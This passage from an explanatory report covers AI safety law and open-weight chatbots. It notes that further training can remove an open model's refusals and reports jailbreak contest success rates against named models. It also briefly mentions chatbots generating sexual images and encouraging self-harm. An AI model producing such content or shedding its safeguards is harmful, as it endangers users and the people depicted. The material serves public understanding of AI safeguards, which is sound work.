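These laws make it harder to weaken safeguards quietly, but they don't cover most of the harms in this dispute. California's law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A sexual image of a classmate or a chatbot that encourages one person to self-harm falls far below that threshold. Virginia and Oregon had to sue over Grok's images under ordinary consumer protection laws. The framework rules also don't list requests that a chatbot must refuse, so a company can write and publish a weaker framework and still comply.

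*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Congress is considering three bills that would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

### Open-weight models and small products

Users who want a chatbot with few restrictions can look beyond OpenAI and Google by downloading an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the numbers the model learned in training, and running it on their own computers. The model then runs without a separate filter unless the user adds one, and further training can remove many of its built-in refusals. SpeechMap found that Mistral's small models were the most permissive of the major companies' models it had tested that people can run at home.

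Open-weight models tend to do badly on safety tests. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that they fared worst in a comparison of how models behave as autonomous agents. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, people tried to break the safeguards of 24 models. Attempts succeeded 11.4% of the time against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest to break, and 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest. Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models without added filters, because a determined user would run them that way.

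The Future of Life Institute gave Mistral the lowest safety score of the nine companies it graded. Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open models, since businesses that use them can add whatever controls they need. It also argued that a few companies shouldn't decide in private what is safe for everyone. The first argument is reasonable for a bank that installs its own filters, but it doesn't help people harmed by someone who downloads the model to avoid filters.

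Developers can build small "uncensored" products on these models cheaply. The owners of these products have no large business customers to lose, and New York's law does not cover companies with less than $500 million in revenue. These products may reduce the pressure on large companies to loosen their safeguards, because the users who most want an unrestricted chatbot already have one, often for free. A large company that loosened its safeguards would risk its reputation to win customers who are unlikely to pay much.
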